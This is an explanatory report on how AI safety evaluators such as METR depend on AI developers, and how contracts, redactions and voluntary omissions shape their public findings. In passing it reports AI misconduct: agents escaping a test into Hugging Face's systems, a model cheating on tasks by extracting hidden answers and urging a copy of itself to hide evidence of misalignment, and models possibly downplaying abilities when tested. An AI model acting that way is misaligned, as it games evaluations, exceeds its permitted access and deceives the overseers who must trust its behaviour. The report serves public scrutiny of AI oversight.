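# How dependence on AI developers shapes what safety organizations say in public

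## Which safety organizations depend on AI developers, and for what

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Other organizations try to reduce the risks of advanced AI by testing models, studying safeguards, giving grants or campaigning for laws. Many of these safety organizations need something from the developers they study or criticize, which may be access to unreleased models, documents, computing power, money, recruits or a chance to be heard. Developers can withdraw most of what they give voluntarily, so an organization that needs it has a reason to be careful about what it says. People in the field disagree about how strong that reason is, and about whether this caution makes AI safer or hides danger from the public.

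### The kinds of organization

Evaluators test developers' models or check developers' claims about safety. The best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. It takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for the use of a model. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who run it. According to its *Scheming research*, in July 2026 it compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with checkpoints, versions of a model saved before release. SecureBio works on biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) counts SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations that supplement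 the company's own.

A closer arrangement appeared in the autumn of 2026, in which evaluators are embedded in a developer and have access close to that of its staff. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave). The access given to "embedded" evaluators varies widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat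 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them without being forced to.

Research groups work on methods and measurements. Redwood Research develops ways to control models that might be working against their developers, and Epoch AI tracks trends in computing, cost and performance. Much of this work needs nothing private from AI developers. But research and evaluation overlap. In 2026, a Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR's *Updates* lists this work among its evaluations and reviews.

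The largest funder of the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put its spending on groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) As a grantmaker, it doesn't test models itself, but it depends on AI developers indirectly, because a grantee that loses access to developers' models may no longer be able to do the work the grant pays for.

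Campaigners try to influence the public and lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also does research, issued a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI calls for a halt to developing the most powerful models, Encode lobbies for AI legislation, and The Midas Project compares what developers do with what they have promised. All of them can work largely from published documents. They need money, but not from developers. A newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, reports that the Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy.

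The table below lists what each kind of organization needs, or could use, from developers. Some organizations refuse part of what developers offer, especially money.

| From developers | Embedded evaluators | Other evaluators | Research groups | Funders | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Essential | Essential for tests before release | For some projects | No | No |
| Internal information | Essential | Some, such as reasoning traces and test results | For some projects | Little | Little |
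| Free tokens and computing | Yes | Yes | Often useful | No | No |
| Fees | Possible; some refuse | Possible; some refuse | Possible | No | No |
| Donations from developers' staff | Possible; some refuse | Possible; some refuse | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Staff | Interviews, entry permits, recruits | Recruits with inside experience | Recruits with inside experience | Some recruits | Little |
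| Influence | Developers must act on findings | Developers must act on findings | Developers must adopt methods | Some | Little; the target is voters and lawmakers |

Campaigners need the least from AI developers, and embedded evaluators need the most. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much an embedded evaluator can need. For six weeks of work, Transluce needs a handful of models (at least one of them internal to OpenAI), the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and safety documents. OpenAI also supplies the computing, devices and desks. It must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access the team finds it needs.

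Developers also benefit from working with evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that they increasingly use outside evaluations to persuade governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. But evaluators depend on developers more than developers depend on any one evaluator. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture and is talking to others, while OpenAI has four organizations in its pilot. Either company could carry on without one of its evaluators, but an evaluator that lost access to either company could no longer examine some of the world's most capable models before release. Donations can't replace that access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't use that money to examine an unreleased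 model if the developer refuses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organization's work relies on strong working relationships with the companies.

### What access is, and why public testing cannot replace it

Access is permission to use a developer's unreleased models, internal documents, staff or systems. Some testing doesn't require it. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. METR occasionally tests models without a developer's involvement. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three are labeled "No company involvement", and all three cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights are free to download. Every listed report on an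 OpenAI or Anthropic model came out of a partnership.

Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage when they can test only the released product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may prevent enough trials for a reliable result. Any danger the tests do reveal has already reached customers. Outsiders remain at a disadvantage to the developer even when they can download a model's weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organizations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure to do so.

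Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels, called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internals. A developer may add a "helpful-only" version that answers even harmful requests, so that evaluators don't mistake a refusal for inability. Grey-box access gives partial views of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives full views of the numbers the model computes as it runs and the signals that guide its training.

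The difference matters a good deal for rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample will need 100,000 answers, on average, to see it once. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a possible next token. Adding these up over the tokens in the dangerous answer gives the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so an evaluator who can read them can calculate the one-in-100,000 figure without ever sampling the answer. Developers have a reason to restrict access to log-probabilities, because competitors can use them to infer a model's size and architecture. Anthropic likewise argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It describes evaluators with deep access as the substitute for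 full publication.

Access also includes how long an evaluator has with a model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests but has little time to design new ones or rerun those that broke.

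All of this concerns a model on its way to release, but some of the gravest risks arise earlier, because developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by starting unauthorized copies of itself or corrupting the training of its successor. How likely this is depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of a finished product can't reveal, as on the model.

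Safety organizations also depend on developers for access to models' reasoning. Recent models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and developers usually keep the raw text from customers. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that a model that produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies could recognize a prompt as one of METR's published tests and play down its abilities. An evaluator who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the model is hiding its abilities or lacks them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had let several organizations read the raw reasoning because some deception might be visible nowhere else.

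Incident records are the hardest thing for safety organizations to do without. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face could reconstruct roughly 17,600 automated actions from its own side, which showed what the agents had done to it. To find out how the agents had reasoned and cooperated, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to work on OpenAI's premises for six days in total for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to METR, the requirements for a thorough investigation include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar episodes.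 An outsider can do none of these without the developer's consent, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what even embedded evaluators should see.

### Four causes of silence

Not every gap in a safety organization's publications is a sign of pressure. In an invented case, an evaluator called Northgate spends a month testing a developer's unreleased model. Its staff learn that the system for monitoring the developer's internal agents was off for nine days in the spring. Northgate's public report does not mention this.

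The public would read the same report under any of several explanations for the missing sentence. The developer may have removed it under a contract with Northgate that allowed this. If the contract left Northgate free to print it, the director may have cut it the night before publication because the developer was about to choose evaluators for its next model. Or the director may have thought that the engineers would repair the system sooner if they heard about the gap in private, and that publishing it would lead other developers to keep evaluators out, in which case fear played no part. Or Northgate's staff may have looked into the nine days, found that a backup had recorded everything, and judged the matter too small to mention.

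An organization may not criticize an AI developer publicly because a contract forbids it, because it fears the consequences, because it thinks silence is the better strategy, or because it sees nothing to criticize. Self-censorship is leaving out something you believe is true and relevant because you fear the consequences for yourself or your organization. Strategic restraint is staying silent because silence or private pressure seems more likely to reduce risk than speaking publicly. A director who thinks "we do more good with access than without it" has both motives, and may not know which of them decided the matter.

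The boundaries of the other causes are also unclear. Northgate may have signed a restrictive contract only because refusal meant no access at all, in which case dependence had its effect months before anyone wrote a report. An organization can see nothing wrong for bad reasons as well as good ones. The developer may never have shown it the relevant records, or its staff may share the developer's assumptions. Transformer describes a field in which safety researchers and developers' employees are friends, former colleagues and partners, and warns that people in such a circle can mistake groupthink for truth.

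Outsiders often cannot tell when a safety organization has kept quiet about an evaluation. METR (2026) says that, to protect confidential information, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they discuss it by codename. There are good security reasons for this, but it also means that few people would notice if an evaluation never led to a publication.

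Contracts, fear and strategy can each keep a safety organization quiet, but the evidence for them differs. Contracts are written down, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. Organizations sometimes defend their strategy publicly. Fear is harder to document, because a person who keeps quiet to protect a relationship rarely says so while the relationship lasts. The remedies differ too. A less restrictive contract would not help an evaluator who fears losing the next one, and guaranteed access would not change the mind of someone who believes that private pressure works better. Judging the effect of dependence on developers therefore requires estimating how much of the silence is due to contracts, fear or strategy, and how much is due to organizations honestly believing they have nothing to report.

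## What contracts let developers approve, delay or cut

Contracts are the easiest of these causes to study, because evaluators sometimes print the terms they worked under at the top of their reports. METR has done this since 2025. Its terms vary considerably between projects, even with the same developer, so interpreting a gap in a METR report requires checking the terms of that report.

### From signature to publication

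An evaluation usually begins with a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal confidential information. The agreement covers what the evaluator learns from the developer, but not what the public can already find out. METR called its agreement for the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "standard". It could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. But people want outside evaluations mainly for information that isn't public, and the agreement covers all of that.

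The developer then provides access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. A developer's choices at this step can limit a report more than any later cut, because the evaluator can't analyze material it never saw. Readers won't know the material was withheld unless the evaluator asked for it and reports the refusal.

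While drafting, a careful evaluator tracks which conclusions depend on confidential material, because the developer may have a right to remove those conclusions. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions. Anthropic had supplied internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

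The developer then reads the draft and may check it for trade secrets or for how it makes the company look. The same people can do both. At OpenAI, the communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. Communications staff have a less obvious role than lawyers in protecting secrets, though they may simply have been coordinating the release.

If the developer objects to a passage and has the right to require changes, the evaluator deletes the passage or rewrites it to remove the confidential information. The evaluator then publishes the report, perhaps after a delay. Delay can matter as much as deletion, since a report published after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

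How far a developer can insist on changes to a report depends on its contractual rights. If the developer held a publication veto over Northgate, the invented evaluator that learned of a nine-day gap in the developer's monitoring, it could block Northgate's whole report. It would seldom have to use the veto, because Northgate would know that the developer might block the report if it refused to make requested changes.

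A redaction right could let the developer remove the sentence about the nine-day lapse in monitoring, but not block the rest of the report. A right to remove any non-public information would cover that sentence, because nobody outside the company knew about the lapse, but a right to protect trade secrets would hardly cover it. When nearly everything in a report comes from inside the developer, a right to remove any non-public information is close to a veto.

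A right to disclose redactions gives readers some of this back. Northgate could report that its conclusion about monitoring depended on material the developer had removed. Readers still wouldn't know about the nine days, but they would know to ask about monitoring. Saying how much a conclusion depends on the missing material is more useful than saying how much is missing, because removing the only evidence for a report's main claim can do more damage than removing fifty technical details.

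### METR's terms since 2023

The table shows how the rights of OpenAI and Anthropic over METR's work have varied.

| Date | METR's work | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude | Nondisclosure agreements |
| August 2025 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| November 2025 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI had to approve the text |
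| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | No company could block it |
| June 2026 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text, and could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
| October 20, 2026 | Review covered by an agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic could veto it |
| November 5, 2026 | Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

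METR ran the 2023 pilots while it was still a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. It later wrote that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It clarified this because some people believed it officially oversaw the developers and would warn the public if it found anything alarming.

Since then, METR's freedom to publish has varied by project rather than growing with each agreement. No company could block the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, though METR voluntarily left some things out. OpenAI had answered the questionnaire for that project, but a month later it required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over reports by METR staff working inside the company. That promise did not cover the review METR published five days later, which Anthropic could veto.

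METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a public forecast can rest partly on confidential evidence. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 42 minutes, a measure called its time horizon. It projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR relied in part on assurances from OpenAI, for instance that the company had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR listed these assurances in a table and said that it had not verified them independently. Beside the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared related confidential information, so readers cannot judge how well that information supports the forecast.

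In a footnote to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not be approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR said the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and to no other changes it considered problematic. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

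An informal understanding works as long as both parties want it to, but if they disagree, the contract's terms apply. METR's conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI little reason to disagree. METR judged that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. If METR had concluded the opposite from internal evidence shortly before a valuable release, OpenAI would have had a strong motive to use its legal right, though nobody knows whether it would have done so.

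Still, OpenAI approved text that reflected badly on its model. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made METR's central measurement, the model's time horizon, nearly useless, because it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also reported that, in incidents inside OpenAI, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's approval of these findings supports METR's account that the review was confined to secrets, but the evidence is one-sided because readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved.

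METR has often reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and has seen what the public versions leave out. In March 2026, it received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, and it reviewed the redactions as well as the argument (METR, 2026). In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report with access to five passages missing from the public version. It also had a supplement containing Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

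In May, METR (2026) did not think that the section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and earlier METR research on how poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys are. An evaluator bound by confidentiality can therefore still tell the public that a developer's argument is weak, but it will find it harder to show why when the reason is in the confidential part.

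### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented case of redaction began with the "employee-like access" that Anthropic announced for six METR staff on October 15, 2026. Anthropic would have no veto over their reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators had less access and weaker rights to publish. The trade press discussed what the arrangement meant for independence, and Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that it raised questions about oversight and transparency.

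By then, METR had spent two months studying how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the work of building their successors, one of the most sensitive questions about any AI developer. If the effect is large, a developer's models could improve faster than outsiders, or even its own staff, can check them. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

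METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR published its report a week after the work ended, so Anthropic's review cannot have delayed it for long.

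Anthropic could limit what METR saw by declining individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, and worked from records and interviews instead. Anthropic still shared more than METR had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.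 METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

METR explained the terms at the top of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the word "narrow" suggests. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the purpose of the redactions was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

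METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that the table and descriptions elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This omission is serious because whether a doubling turns into something much faster depends on whether a shortage of computing power or good ideas will slow Anthropic down. By Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public can't examine the analysis behind that conclusion.

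The evidence that Anthropic did release was valuable, and outside testing could not have revealed it. METR could publish scores for models that Anthropic had never sold, along with the dates when most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue from the released models alone that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models make that argument untenable.

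Redaction matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Readers who can't see that material have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, whereas if the missing material were a single decisive number, they might be content to trust that METR had copied it correctly. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers have to trust it "much more than would be ideal."

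The alarming conclusion appeared in full, and Anthropic said that it broadly agreed, so the redactions seem unlikely to have been an attempt to bury bad news. But they removed the strongest support for that conclusion from the public version. Mowshowitz reads the report as the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and thinks the full case is stronger. Someone with only the published analysis could reasonably reach a lower estimate, particularly since METR's own falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A government that wanted good evidence before restricting the company would find the public version easier to dismiss than the one METR saw.

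### Anthropic's public and private wording

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements about research speed with what Anthropic had written privately. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." This factor compares the speed of research with and without AI, whereas METR's doubling refers to the rate at which models improve. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in the claim because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer captured further gains.

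The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

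The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic's staff could defend the wording in good faith if they expected the true figure to be lower still. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might well imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. When a safety policy has thresholds, whether a result is "below" or "about at" one of them can be the most important thing in the report.

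METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as METR's assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 had been low. But METR contradicted the company by saying it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It did so even though Anthropic could have redacted non-public information from this review too. The correction came nearly three months after the Risk Report.

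### The case for confidentiality

METR defends confidentiality in principle, though it has more reason than most to want freedom to publish. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and "very reasonable" for developers to check drafts for accidental leaks. A developer that expected everything it showed an evaluator to be published would show very little, which would leave the evaluator with less worth publishing.

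Publishing the secrets in the Anthropic case could also have sped up AI development. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each domain and forecasts for a future model. A rival with this information could learn which investments were working without taking months and using a great deal of computing power to find out. People who believe AI is advancing too fast therefore have reason to hesitate before publishing it, even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits, and that reason is strongest for those most worried by METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, responded after the assessment came out. According to Brinsa, he granted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive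 and could show other developers how to speed up.

Another reason for secrecy is that criminals could use what is published. A detailed account of how a model helps with a dangerous biological experiment would help someone who wanted to carry it out. Details of a weakness in safeguards carry a similar risk until the weakness is fixed. Northgate could publish its nine-day gap quite safely once the developer had repaired the monitoring system, but criminals could exploit a gap that was still open.

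Evaluators can also be targets of theft. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others systematically probed METR's infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer that lets such an organization see its most valuable secrets is taking a real risk, so it's natural for it to want some control over what information the organization releases.

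Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He is right that a redacted assessment is better than none. On November 4, nobody outside Anthropic could have given a well-supported estimate of how fast its unreleased models were improving.

It remains unsettled who should decide what to remove. A fact that would help a rival may also prompt a regulator to act, and the company has an interest in hiding it either way. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and readers can't check whether each cut served the stated purpose. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. The arguments for secrecy are strongest for rivals and criminals, and much weaker for a public body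 that can keep the material confidential. A committee of the British Parliament later requested that kind of disclosure.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent a letter to Pip White, the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. He asked for METR's complete assessment by December 4, or else an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Nine days earlier, the committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. The gaps it identified in the British approach included a lack of statutory powers for access to models and the independent verification of safety claims.

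White refused on the day of the deadline. She wrote in her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the redactions had removed confidential information that was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions. She accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." She also described METR's findings as serious and thought it right for the committee to examine them.

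Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. In his letter on *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still receive it in confidence. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

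His second letter is a better test of Anthropic's argument than the first. If the danger is that competitors would learn how to go faster, letting a handful of legislators read the report under strict conditions would create little risk. There would be some, because any reader could leak it, and the committee would also need to share the evidence with technical advisers who could interpret it. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, which already tests the company's models and has the staff to understand such material. She did not offer to show the missing evidence to the institute either.

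METR's agreement with Anthropic allows it to disclose that material is missing and how much depended on it, but not the material itself, so METR cannot resolve the dispute by sharing its own copy. The US Congress could bypass that agreement by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report and whatever else it knows, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz has endorsed.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

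The terms of OpenAI's November 2026 pilots give evaluators more freedom than METR had in June. All four evaluators work within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and each publishes independently. Unlike those in the GPT-5.6 Sol report, their conclusions don't need OpenAI's approval, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

A request for delay can be proper. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company time to fix it before making it public, and an evaluator that found a hole in OpenAI's monitoring would have good reason to do the same. A delay that lasted until after a release, with nothing to fix, would be harder to justify. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the evaluator can refuse, although an organization that hopes for a second pilot may feel less free to do so.

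The agreed scope may matter more than either of these rights. Under its terms, Anthropic gave METR broad access and then redacted much of what METR had learned. OpenAI can limit what evaluators learn by agreeing in advance on what each will study and by deciding whether to grant further requests. If Transluce has no access to a set of records, its report will need no redactions about them and may look more complete than METR's assessment of Anthropic. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness. METR could publish a list of important evidence that Anthropic had removed only because Anthropic had let METR see it.

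## What evaluators leave out by choice

Evaluators also leave out things their contracts would let them publish. The clearest admission comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies could block the report, but METR wrote in the second footnote of the executive summary that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

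It let companies withdraw silently, set a high bar for contesting their redactions, left out some unflattering claims, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

### The silent exit

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to private information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it gave that approval, so it could read METR's private findings about itself before deciding whether to appear in the public report.

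Suppose five companies join an assessment like this one. The evaluator finds that staff at four of them could quickly shut down a runaway agent, but staff at the fifth probably couldn't. The fifth company reads its private report and withdraws. The public report then covers only the other four, and its reassuring results are accurate. Readers will probably conclude that the leading companies have the problem under control, although the evaluator found that one of the five probably doesn't.

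A clean report is weaker evidence when companies can withdraw without readers knowing. Suppose an evaluator tests five companies, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a serious weakness. If none can withdraw, all five will get a clean result about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), so a clean report is real evidence about the group. If companies with a weakness always withdraw, every report that appears will be clean, however bad the industry is. Real companies would be less predictable, since some would withdraw over a legal dispute and some weak ones would stay. But readers can't correct for withdrawals if they don't know how many companies started.

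The four published results are still evidence about those four companies, and they can support any conclusion that needs only one example. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized deployments, and no result from a missing company would change that. It also concluded that agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, but extending that conclusion to the whole industry assumes that no missing company was an exception. The silent exit therefore weakens METR's reassuring finding much more than its worrying one.

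There is no public sign that any company left. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a METR policy with six levels of secrecy that covers relationships with developers as well as their models, so even some of METR's staff might not know if one had. The arrangement can also cast suspicion on companies that did nothing wrong. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted "frontier risk assessments": the four in the report and Amazon. METR has run other pilots, so the list isn't evidence that Amazon joined the 2026 exercise and withdrew. But METR's silence doesn't rule that out, because METR would also have said nothing if Amazon had withdrawn.

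METR had a reason to let companies withdraw privately. The process had no established template, and a company that feared the embarrassment of a public withdrawal might have refused to start. METR could have published the number of companies that started but not their names, though with so few leading developers, people would soon have guessed which ones had withdrawn.

### Redactions, unflattering claims and comparisons

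The pilot agreements let companies redact or anonymize their own non-public information, but METR decided how hard to contest a redaction and when to tell readers about one. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The report left out some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims without explicitly noting their removal. Its opening statement that no other important information is missing therefore doesn't rule out many undisclosed cuts.

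Readers lose the examples that would let them disagree with METR. An engineer who reads a detailed account of an agent breaking a rule might recognize a harmless bug or see something worse than METR did. A general statement that agents sometimes break rules gives the engineer nothing to check. Anonymous examples are better than none, but each of the four companies can let the public assume that the incident happened at one of the others.

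METR showed similar restraint in its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the argument but states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

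In the Frontier Risk Report, METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." That is a reasonable ground for a cut, but METR didn't say whether it was equally strict about weak claims favorable to a company. Suppose an evaluator has twenty minor observations about a company, ten good and ten bad, all equally uncertain. If it prints all the good ones and two of the bad ones, it can justify every cut and still give too favorable a picture.

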